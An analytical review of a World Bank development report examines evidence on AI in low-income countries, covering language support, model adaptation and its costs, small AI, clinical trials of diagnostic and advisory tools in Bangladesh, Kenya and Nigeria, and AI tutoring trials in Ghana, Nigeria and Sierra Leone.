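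More natural tests also find a gap, at least in small models. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2026) tested 19 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the internal values that store what a model has learned) on about 15,000 questions in five dialects, and their scores varied substantially by dialect. Large general models look stronger. In *Do language families matter?*, they were slightly better than the best specialized system at classifying Algerian Arabic texts as positive or negative, and almost as good as the best one for Moroccan Arabic.

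### Population and culture

A medical model can fail because its new patients differ from those it was trained on. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals in a low-middle and high income country* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested, at two hospitals in Viet Nam, a tool that British researchers had trained to identify COVID-19 patients from blood tests and vital signs. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen infected patient as more likely to be infected than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the tool scored between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain.

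| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| New model, trained only on Ho Chi Minh City patients | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| British model, retrained on Ho Chi Minh City patients | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Unchanged, the tool was nearly useless. In Ho Chi Minh City it wrongly flagged about 86 percent of uninfected patients.

The Bank attributes the failure to differences between the British and Vietnamese populations, but the type of hospital may matter as much. At the British sites, 4 to 12 percent of patients had COVID-19, compared with 75 and 65 percent at the Vietnamese sites, which treat only infectious diseases and took the most severe cases. Patients there without COVID-19 probably had another serious infection, which is harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than an injury such as a broken leg. The same tool might have failed at a specialist hospital in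 London. A health ministry should therefore test a tool in the kind of clinic that will use it, not just in the right country.

The Bank has less evidence on cultural assumptions. One of its examples is that facial recognition misjudges the gender of women from developing countries more often, but this has more to do with whose faces were in the training data than with culture. A better example is a study in which models from rich countries repeatedly linked good qualities to some groups in India and bad qualities to others.

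According to *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude expresses different values in different languages. In English it tends to challenge the user's assumptions, while in Arabic it defers to the user and keeps its answers short. In Indonesian it does what the user asks without mentioning that it is unsure. A nurse in Jakarta could therefore get the same answer as a nurse in London but with fewer warnings, a difference that a multiple-choice test would not detect.

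### Ways to adapt a model

The Bank describes five ways to fit AI to a place, which generally get more expensive down the list.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Local documents | The same model, answering from those documents |
| Fine-tuning | A small set of examples of the task | The same model, better at that task |
| Distillation | A larger model's answers | A small model that imitates the larger one |
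| Continued pretraining | Billions of words of new text | An existing model with new knowledge or languages |
| Training from scratch | All the text and computing power a model needs | A new model |

#### Local documents and translation

In retrieval-augmented generation, developers split documents into passages and store them in a searchable database. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. If a rule changes, staff only have to replace the document. The government of Buenos Aires, working with Amazon Web Services, added retrieval-augmented generation to Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot, to help people through more than 1,300 official procedures. The Bank doesn't say in this chapter whether Boti's answers improved.

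Good documents are little help if the model can't read the user's language. For languages with almost no digital text, *BYOL* (2026) recommends translating the question into a better-supported language and translating the answer back. When Adelani and colleagues translated their questions into English, Gemma 2 27B's average score rose from 37 to 48 percent, but GPT-4o's fell from 59 to 50 percent. A model that already understands a language loses more from translation errors than it gains from working in English.

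#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes some or all of a model's parameters. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a British model in Viet Nam, and it performed slightly better than a model trained from scratch, although the difference could have been due to chance. Both performed worse than the original model had in Britain.

When adapting a model to a language, the examples can cost more than the computing. Adelani and colleagues paid $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria to have 1,020 test items translated, or 54 and 35 cents per item. At those rates, 10,000 examples would cost about $5,400 in South Africa or $3,500 in Nigeria.

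#### Distillation

Distillation can avoid that expense by having a large "teacher" model write the examples. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to invent questions in a language, answer them, and translate thousands of English conversations. They then trained a small IBM model on the results. They did this for 54 languages, at less than $50 each.

The small models learned language better than facts. On average, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points in reading comprehension but by only 1.9 points in general knowledge. In the 14 languages the team studied most closely, the general knowledge score was 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four answers. The method works only for languages the teacher model can already write, and the Bank notes a concern that distillation copies the abilities of someone else's model.

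#### Continued pretraining

Latam-GPT is an example of continued pretraining. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinated nearly 200 professionals from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries, who further trained Meta's Llama 3 on Spanish and Portuguese texts from the region.

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained several open-weight models on about 26 billion tokens covering 20 African languages. Training Google's Gemma 3 12B on plain text in those languages raised its translation score from 53 to 66. But its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier. When the team added computer code, mathematics and machine-translated articles, the mathematics score rose to 30.9 and the knowledge score to 48.5. A government that trains a model only on local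 newspapers may therefore improve its fluency but slightly weaken its mathematics and general knowledge.

The team used up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. One run of a 12-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1,300 hours on a single H100 at typical efficiency, which would cost $2,600 to $3,900 at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would cost far more.

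#### Training from scratch

In February 2026, the Indian company Sarvam AI launched two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. India's government gave the company access to more than 4,000 H100 chips for six months. At the same assumed rent, using the chips around the clock for that period would cost $35 million to $53 million. The Bank estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

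Training a model from scratch isn't always expensive, though. *SozKZ* (2026) describes Kazakh models with 50 million to 600 million parameters, and Lelapa AI's InkubaLM is also small. A model's size affects the cost more than the choice of method does, which the Bank's ranking obscures.

### What counts as small AI

The Bank mainly uses "small" for models that have few parameters or do one narrow job, such as recognizing a crop disease, but it extends the term to large cloud models that people reach by text message or voice call. In February 2026 Johannes Zutt, a World Bank official, defined small AI as practical, affordable and locally relevant AI that works where connectivity, data, skills and infrastructure are limited, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* (2026). The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes small AI as solutions that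 run on everyday devices.

Under these definitions, small AI is AI that requires little from its user. That is a sensible goal for a development bank, but it makes the evidence confusing, because two of the five applications that the Bank presents as small AI, including the mathematics tutor Rori, run on large models. Their success is therefore not evidence for small models.

Model size determines where a model can run:

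| Parameters | Memory | Where it runs | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 GB | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 GB | One server | Local network |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 GB | Data center | Constant internet |

The Bank assumes two bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes, far more than a cheap phone has. Developers can compress each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality, so that a model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.5 gigabytes. Small models have also become more capable. The smallest model that performed about as well as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. However, this comparison is based on tests in English.

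The Bank's case for small AI is strongest for narrow models. Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, works offline on a phone and has been more accurate than government farm advisers. A small model that researchers fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets detected hate speech better than a much larger one. Narrow models are also easier to test because each does only one task.

People can reach a large AI model from phones without internet access. Ask Viamo Anything lets people in countries such as Zambia and Pakistan dial a local number, ask a question aloud, and hear a spoken answer from a model running in the cloud. Callers need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. First-time callers typically ask about one or two topics. After five to ten calls, they have longer conversations on three to five topics. The Bank interprets this as growing trust, but people who got useless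 answers would have stopped calling, so repeat callers would look more satisfied even if no one's trust had grown.

Phone-sized models are also weakest at voice. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) includes spoken, open-ended questions about local culture in African languages. Google's Gemma 3n, which is small enough for a phone, answered 9 to 26 percent correctly, depending on the language, while its large cloud model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 51 to 82 percent. For a farmer who speaks Hausa and can't read, calling a large model is a much better option than running a small one on the phone, as long as there is a signal.

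### Do general models make local ones unnecessary?

General-purpose models probably make local models unnecessary for many online uses. Fable 5.2 already does so well in Yoruba and Swahili that a local model could do only slightly better on that kind of test, and a local team would have to retrain its model repeatedly to keep up. Latam-GPT, for example, is built on Llama 3, which came out in 2024, before much of the recent progress.

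Adaptation can make a model worse. In *AfrIFact*, the African version of Gemma 3 12B that Yu and colleagues built scored 35 to 39 percent in African languages, while Google's own version scored 52 to 57 percent. The comparison is partly unfair because Yu's team had not trained its model to follow instructions. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) also found that Africa-adapted models were worse at teaching African languages to English speakers than the models they were adapted from. The tutoring task was unlike anything in their extra training.

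General models are also cheaper, except at very high volumes. Suppose a ministry's chatbot uses 1,000 tokens per question. At $0.07 per million tokens, the 2024 price for a model about as good as the first ChatGPT, a million questions cost $70. Running its own server on one suitable chip, rented at $2 an hour, would cost the ministry about $1,460 a month, so it would save money only above about 21 million questions a month. For a better commercial model at $3 per million tokens, the break-even point falls to about 490,000 questions. It falls further for languages in non-Latin scripts, because models often split their words into many more tokens and the ministry pays for each one.

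However, a cloud model does not work without an internet connection, and some 2.2 billion people are offline. A hospital or court may also have to keep its records in the country, which it can do by running an open-weight model on its own server.

The best results also come from the most expensive models. Fable 5.2 scores 1.5 percent lower in Yoruba than in English, while Haiku 5.5 scores 13 percent lower. A clinic that can afford only the cheaper model gets worse service in Yoruba than in English, which is a reason to adapt small models even if large ones no longer need it.

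Published tests also cover few languages. Anthropic's page lists only two from Sub-Saharan Africa. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, according to *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026), which uses the benchmark's uneven results to argue for small, efficient models. Shikwambane wrote it for Lelapa AI, which makes such models. The results show that many languages have too little data, but they give less support to the case for small models, which also need data.

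Small models also have a weakness in safety. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested how well models recognize harmful requests in ten African languages. Strong general models kept much of their English performance, but the specialized filters that developers often add to smaller models did much worse than in English. Even the best general models averaged only 54 percent on a combined measure of accuracy when they had to classify the type of harm in a request. A team that builds a local chatbot may therefore have to build its safety filter as well.

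The two approaches also depend on each other. Kakugo's cheap models learned from a large general one, and Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate their training articles. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) similarly argues, using Luxembourgish, that general models provide a quick start but lasting quality takes local texts and knowledge. Luxembourgish is close to German and its speakers are rich, so most African languages will need more local work.

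The Bank wants governments to open their data and provide computing power, because companies have little reason to serve people who can't pay. Data is a safer investment than a national language model, because data can improve any model, while a national one may be obsolete within a year or two. Testing is better value still, because at the rates Adelani and colleagues paid, a ministry could have 1,000 questions translated for less than $600 and find out whether an existing model already works in its language before paying for a new one.

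## AI in clinics and hospitals

AI has helped clinics in developing countries most when it does one narrow job, such as detecting disease in eye photographs. The evidence is weaker for large language models that advise health workers on whole consultations. In trials in Kenya and Nigeria, this advice improved the written record but made little or no measurable difference to patients.

Chapter 5 of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 describes language models in frontline health care as "not yet a priority". This conclusion fits poorly with the report's central argument, which starts from the shortage of doctors.

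### Eye screening

Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries. The Bank considers medical imaging one of the best-developed uses of AI. One of the Bank's main examples is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of an automated system at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh. All 993 participants had diabetes and received the AI exam. On 51 randomly chosen days, patients whom the AI found free of eye disease could leave without seeing a specialist, while on the other 54 days everyone saw one.

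The Bank writes that AI increased the number of patients screened per day by 39.5 percent. The trial measured completed visits per hour of specialist time among patients with diabetes, which rose from 1.14 to 1.59. Visits per day rose by a similar 37 percent, but "screened" is misleading because participants had the AI exam on both intervention and control days. Among all the clinic's patients, including those without diabetes, the gain was 21 percent.

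Specialists didn't see patients with diabetes any faster. The published totals work out to 1.12 of these patients per specialist hour on both kinds of day. The whole gain came from 331 people whom the AI cleared.

The effect on patients' sight is less clear. The hospital scheduled about as many treatments per day with AI as without it. Measured against human graders' decisions, the AI caught 94 percent of the patients who needed a specialist and correctly cleared 84 percent of the others. At those rates, it would have missed five or six cases among the 331 patients. As a precaution, the hospital advised these patients to have a general eye exam in three months instead of the usual twelve, which would use up some of the time saved.

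Abramoff and colleagues give no costs, but on the AI days, 494 AI exams replaced 331 specialist visits, or about 1.5 exams per visit. The system would therefore save money only if a specialist visit cost more than about 1.5 times as much as an AI exam, including the camera and an operator's time. A crowded hospital might still want the system because the same specialists could treat more people. The trial covered only three specialists at one hospital, and at least one author is affiliated with the system's maker, Digital Diagnostics.

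Poor conditions in a clinic can make an accurate tool much less useful. In Thailand, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google found in 2020 that an eye-screening tool rejected more than 20 percent of the images nurses took, because of the lighting in the clinics. In Rangpur, where staff gave every patient drops to widen their pupils and took up to three sets of pictures, the AI could not grade about 3 percent of patients. A ministry that wants similar results in village clinics may have to pay for darkened rooms and eye drops as well as software.

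Faster results can also make patients more likely to act on a referral. In Rwanda, patients whose images AI graded immediately were 30.1 percent more likely to do so than those who had to wait for a human grader, according to the Bank.

### Tuberculosis

The Bank uses tuberculosis screening to show how much the value of AI depends on what a clinic already has. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for this screening. An Indian government assessment found one such product, Qure.ai's qXR, more accurate and cheaper than radiologists at clinics in Maharashtra. In Nigeria, health workers used AI with portable X-ray machines at lung health camps. Adding the AI found only eight more cases than asking about symptoms alone, and it raised costs significantly.

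These results are compatible. The clinics in Maharashtra already took X-rays and paid someone to read them, so the software replaced an existing cost. In Nigeria, the program had to pay for machines and licenses that a questionnaire does not need.

False alarms add to the cost because everyone the software flags needs another test. In a hypothetical example, a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and the software catches 90 of them. Each confirmatory test is assumed to cost $10.

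| Healthy people wrongly flagged | People who need another test | Cost of these tests | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,070 | $20,700 | $230 |
| 10% | 1,080 | $10,800 | $120 |

Halving the false alarms nearly halves the cost of these tests per case found, even though the software finds no more tuberculosis. The same applies to Cough Against TB, an Indian tool that analyzes the sound of a cough recorded on a phone instead of an X-ray. Its equipment is much cheaper, but frequent false alarms could use up the savings.

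X-ray screening may still be worth a high cost per case because it can find people who have no symptoms yet, whom a questionnaire would miss and who might infect others. The Bank also cites a trial in Malawi in which computer-aided screening helped more patients start treatment.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these trials of AI advice took place at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Kenya, clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often do the work of doctors. Those in the trial saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

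The model read the notes as the clinical officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The officer could follow or ignore the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version, and that the model was not trained specifically on Kenyan patient data.

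The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. The clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups, so the team adjusted for clinic and clinical officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase.

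The advice may still have been useful. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, a large effect to expect from a tool that can only make suggestions. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The clinics also had regular audits and good electronic records, which left less room for improvement than in a typical public clinic.

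Some of the benefit may have been lost because clinical officers often did not fully follow the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model raised a red alert and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts judged 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

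The Bank writes that the Kenyan tool improved adherence to guidelines, including those on drug choice and dosage. The randomized trial found that clinicians with AI wrote better treatment plans, but it found no difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics or antimalarials correctly. The Bank also cites an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics, which found fewer treatment errors and may be the source of the claim.

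Using the model cost about $0.04 per patient. At the trial's central estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 patients, that would be $8 per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient, although the team did not plan that comparison in advance. These figures exclude computers, training and technical support, which would probably cost a public clinic far more than the model.

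### Too many tests in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a stricter check on AI advice. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

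The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients after receiving the advice, and said that the model helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases. The physicians saw much less benefit. They found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The advice slightly reduced the share of plans that left out a needed medicine, by 2.5 percentage points from 38 percent.

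The team also tested patients for three common conditions, so it could compare the tests each plan called for with the conditions patients had.

| Condition | Tests ordered by health workers alone | With AI advice | By physicians | Patients with an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54% | 50% | 24% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 8% | 12% | 4% | 4.2% |
| Anemia | 9% | 15% | 5% | 10.9% |

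AI advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests, which was sensible, though they still ordered twice as many as physicians did. The revised plans also called for about 24 more anemia tests among 449 patients. These would have caught only about one more case, whereas testing 24 patients at random would probably have found two or three. The numbers are too small to show that the model did worse than chance, but there is no sign that it picked the right patients to test.

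This happened even though the team had written the model's instructions to discourage excessive testing. Grady McPeak and colleagues had found in 2024 that a language model recommended too many laboratory tests at a Nigerian clinic. Unnecessary tests are a serious problem where patients pay for their own care, because they may leave patients with less money for medicine.

One possible explanation is that the model had only what the health worker had written down. Its advice improved when the team gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers, who followed about a third of the suggestions, were also only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physicians'.

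#### Why expert reviews can mislead

In Kano, academic doctors also reviewed the notes on 59 selected patients without meeting them. They found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the physicians who had examined them saw an improvement of less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

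The academics had more training and may have been right in some cases, especially about treating high blood pressure. But a language model is very good at writing readable notes, so reviewers who see only the notes may rate it too highly. Experts in the Kenyan trial also judged diagnoses and treatment plans from the records, which is a reason for caution about the improvements found there.

An alternative is to give the model audio of the consultation. When researchers in Rwanda tried this, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

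### Messages, malaria tests and medicine stocks

AI can also help patients before they reach a clinic. PROMPTS, a free text-message service from the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, sends pregnant women and new mothers advice and appointment reminders. The women can text questions to a helpdesk, where AI sorts them by topic and urgency, answers about 86 percent automatically and passes the rest to trained staff.

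*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,139 women from 40 health facilities. Staff at about half of the facilities offered women the service. The study used phone surveys to build six indices, covering areas such as knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. Five of the six improved, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. An improvement of 0.08 would move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

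The exception was seeking care for danger signs, such as heavy bleeding, where the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. That is disappointing, because a helpdesk that spots urgent messages should be most useful there. The women reported their own behavior, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health. It also tested the whole package, so the reminders alone might have produced much of the benefit. Even so, small gains can be worthwhile in a service that had already enrolled more than 750,000 women.

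Other uses don't require medical judgment. In Kenya, pharmacies use AI to read photographs of malaria tests, so that subsidies for malaria drugs can go to people who have the disease. According to the Bank, this led more people to get tested and lowered the cost of treatment per infected patient. In Sierra Leone, a machine learning tool that helps distribute supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent.

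### Few studies measure what happens to patients

A background paper for the Bank by Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert shows how rarely researchers test health AI under realistic conditions. In March 2026 they used GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers, and found 9,762 studies of AI-based digital health. They then narrowed these down:

- 22 percent concerned tools that support frontline staff when they see patients.
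- Less than 4 percent also tested such a tool with the intended staff and real patient data.
- Only 57 studies, or 0.6 percent, did so in a low-resource setting.
- Of those, 17 measured a causal effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care.

The last number is the count of studies that could detect an effect, whether or not they found one. The review leaves out tools that patients use on their own, so it does not cover all the causal evidence on health AI. But more than 99 percent of the studies it found give a health minister little evidence on whether an AI tool would help the staff of a rural clinic. Sautmann, an economist at the Bank, also co-wrote the Kano study, which may help explain the frank discussion of language models in the Bank's chapter.

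In a survey updated in April 2026, Miller (2025) counted 38 community health worker programs that use AI in low- and middle-income countries, including 23 in Sub-Saharan Africa and 14 in South Asia.

### Hard diagnoses and ordinary patients

The newest AI systems can outperform doctors at diagnosis, at least in simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

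The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its results probably understate what AI advice could now achieve. A better model might recommend fewer pointless tests and explain its advice more persuasively.

But a simulated patient answers every question, and the result of any test in the file is available at once. A clinic without a laboratory can't order most of those tests, and its patients may not be able to afford them or come back for the results. A medical journal also chooses cases because they are puzzling, whereas most patients in the Nairobi clinics had ordinary infections, and about 98 percent of patients there avoided treatment failure without AI. An adviser there has to notice the few patients in danger and leave the others alone. Microsoft's results are better evidence for using AI at a referral hospital that has a laboratory but few specialists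 than at clinics like these.

### What a health ministry should buy

A ministry should start with tools that replace a cost it already has, such as X-ray software where clinics take X-rays but lack radiologists. Stock management is also a good candidate because a small team can run it centrally. Eye screening makes sense at crowded hospitals if they can treat the people it refers, since finding more patients when surgeons are fully booked will only lengthen the queue.

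A health ministry also has to compare AI with other uses of the money. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial in which posting one more physician to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved care and patients' health. A physician costs far more than software, but the benefit is much better established. In *AI for social good*, J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, lists the cost-effectiveness of health AI compared with alternatives among its priorities for future research, so a ministry may not find an estimate to use.

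Before buying a tool, the ministry should try it in a few of its own clinics, with their usual staff and lighting, and count how many patients get the right treatment. A supplier's accuracy figures are not enough to justify a purchase. Regulators may not be much help with this. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that the Nairobi tool was outside its remit.

Language models that advise health workers are cheap enough to test but not yet good enough to roll out everywhere without testing. A ministry whose clinics already have electronic records could turn on the advice in a randomly chosen half of them and compare the results with those of the other half. Detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, which was too many for 16 private clinics, but a national health service could manage it.

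## AI in schools

AI tutors have raised test scores in several trials in developing countries, mostly where teachers ran or supervised the sessions. But students who let a chatbot do their work can learn less than students who never had one. The evidence on AI assistants for teachers is more limited, because the best-known study of such an assistant in a low-income country did not measure what students learned.

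### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rising Academies, a network of schools in Ghana, developed Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp. Rori has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions, and it gives students who struggle a hint before showing them a worked solution. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Rori at 11 of the network's schools. At five of them, chosen at random, students got a phone to use Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. Students at the other six had no access to it.

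Everyone took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Scores rose by an average of 5.1 points with Rori and 2.1 points without it. Dividing the 3-point difference by the standard deviation of the scores, a little over 8 points, gives an effect size of about 0.36. That is large for education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median effect size of 0.10 across 747 randomized trials.

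Henkel and colleagues report that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand. But they calculated this as if they had randomized 477 students individually, when they had actually randomized 11 schools. Students at the same school share teachers and circumstances, so their scores tend to rise or fall together. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in students' gains, the margin of error would more than double and the result would be borderline significant.

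About 30 percent of students at the Rori schools missed the second test, compared with 20 percent at the other schools, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. The Rori students also did up to an hour more mathematics a week, so an extra hour with a workbook might have produced some of the same gain. The students were in grades 3 to 8 and about 12 years old on average, but the test covered only material from grades 3 to 5. The trial therefore shows older children catching up on basic mathematics. It took place at schools that belong to the tutor's developer.

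Each additional student might cost $5 per year once the program is running. This figure excludes setup costs and the time of the teachers who were present to fix technical problems. It also depends on how many students share a phone. A $60 phone that lasts three years costs $20 a year, or $4 per student if five students share it, leaving $1 of the $5 for everything else.

### Tutors in other classrooms

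The World Bank puts the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations, based on 17 estimates from six studies in five countries. Six of the 17 estimates come from Saga Education, an American program that alternates human tutors with practice software. Its students took part in 2018–2020, before ChatGPT existed. Little of the evidence is about chatbots, although leaving out Saga barely changes the simple average. The Bank warns that published results from small pilots may overstate the benefits.

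One of the six studies, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), describes six weeks of after-school English sessions in Nigeria, in which teachers guided secondary students in using Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The Bank's chart shows a gain of 0.31, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.23. Students also gained 0.21 on their third-term exam, which is reassuring because the program would have had less influence on what that exam covered.

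A newer trial in Sierra Leone has a stronger design than the one in Ghana. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 classrooms, with 1,763 students, in 12 government-supported schools. Half of the classrooms used Google's chatbot Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The chatbot ran in a mode that asks guiding questions, and students worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had planned. Both groups had the same number of mathematics lessons, so extra lesson time can't explain any difference in their results.

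The Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. During the trial, a staff member at each school charged devices and fixed problems. A national program would have to pay for similar help, or some lessons would fail.

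Studies in rich countries have also had encouraging results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that a Google model in Britain helped students correct mathematics mistakes as well as human tutors did. But a human tutor checked every message, so this approach would be of little help to a country without enough tutors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

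### Turning scores into years of schooling

Researchers often convert effect sizes into years of schooling to make them easier to understand. The World Bank infers from a study by David Evans and Fei Yuan that students in developing countries take at least 4.7 years to gain one standard deviation. At that rate, students gain about 0.21 standard deviations a year, so the average tutoring effect of 0.12 equals a little over half a year of schooling.

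| Trial | Length | Effect size | New rank of a median student | Years of schooling at the Bank's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, mathematics | 7 months | 0.36 | 64th percentile | 1.7 |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 8 weeks | 0.26 | 60th percentile | 1.2 |
| Nigeria, English | 6 weeks | 0.23 | 59th percentile | 1.1 |

Henkel and colleagues instead reached their figure of about one year by comparing Rori's extra 3 points with the 2.1 points that other students gained between the two tests. At that pace, 3 points would take nine or ten months. Google and Fab AI also cite Evans and Yuan but give a range of 1.2 to 1.7 years for Sierra Leone. The top of that range implies 6.6 years per standard deviation, which would make Rori's effect worth 2.4 years, compared with nine or ten months by Henkel and colleagues' method.

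Converting learning gains into years of schooling also makes a program look more effective where schools are worse. A program that adds 0.2 standard deviations counts as two years of schooling if students normally gain 0.1 a year, but as six months if they normally gain 0.4, although it adds the same amount of learning in both cases.

The measured gain also depends on the test. An American vocabulary tutor in the Bank's chart raised second graders' vocabulary knowledge by 0.55 standard deviations but their reading comprehension by only 0.01. At 4.7 years of school per standard deviation, those gains convert to 2.6 years and about two and a half weeks. A student who gains "1.2 years" in eight weeks has improved at the material on one test but has not covered a year's curriculum. Percentiles are harder to misread than years of school.

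### Weaker students and those who can't read

In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics benefited most from Gemini. The estimated effect was about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Google and Fab AI suspect that lower motivation and poorer digital and reading skills held weaker students back.

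Tutors such as Rori explain mathematics in writing, which is a barrier for children who cannot yet read well. Every student in the Gemini trial was at least 13, so it provides little evidence about children who are just starting school. A spoken tutor could help, but models small enough to run on a phone are still poor at answering spoken questions in African languages. The Bank's chart includes a Chinese study of a chatbot that discussed stories with kindergarten children. The children learned more words, with an effect of 0.19, but on average did no better at understanding the stories. The study's title reports better comprehension among children with higher language skills, so a spoken tutor may also help strong students most.

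A better-tested option for children who can't read is to group them by what they know instead of by age and have a teacher work at their level. Henkel and colleagues cite a gain of 0.28 from this approach, known as Teaching at the Right Level. It requires training and timetable changes, which is partly why developers hope software can do some of the same work.

The World Bank cites a 2026 study by Angel Chung and colleagues in which disadvantaged students gained most from an AI tutor that chose problems to suit each student. The Bank says the comparison group had no chatbot, but according to Contractor and Reyes, that group used the same tutor with problems in a fixed order. The study is therefore evidence for matching problems to students, not for chatbots in general.

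### Assistants for teachers

An AI assistant for teachers doesn't require students to have phones or be able to type a question. The developers of a chatbot in Sierra Leone designed it for teachers partly because teachers were more likely than students to own a phone, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023).

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 40,350 messages that 469 teachers and principals sent to this chatbot over 17 months. More than two-thirds of the messages asked for facts or explanations, and 11 percent were about lesson plans or tests. A thousand AI answers cost $0.30, including computing, while the mobile data to load a thousand web pages cost $2.41. The average web page used about 3,000 times as much data as an AI answer.

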